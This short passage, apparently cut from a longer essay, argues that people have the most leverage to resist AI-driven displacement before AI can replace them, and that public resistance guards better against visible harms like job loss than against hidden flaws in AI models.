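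A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most leverage before AI can replace them, which is also when the danger is least obvious. If they wait until they have clearly lost influence, they may find it harder to regain, just as repair slows in the earlier model as oversight weakens.

Public resistance also protects people better from dangers they can see. People notice when they lose their jobs or when officials stop answering them, but they would not see a hidden flaw in an AI company's latest model.
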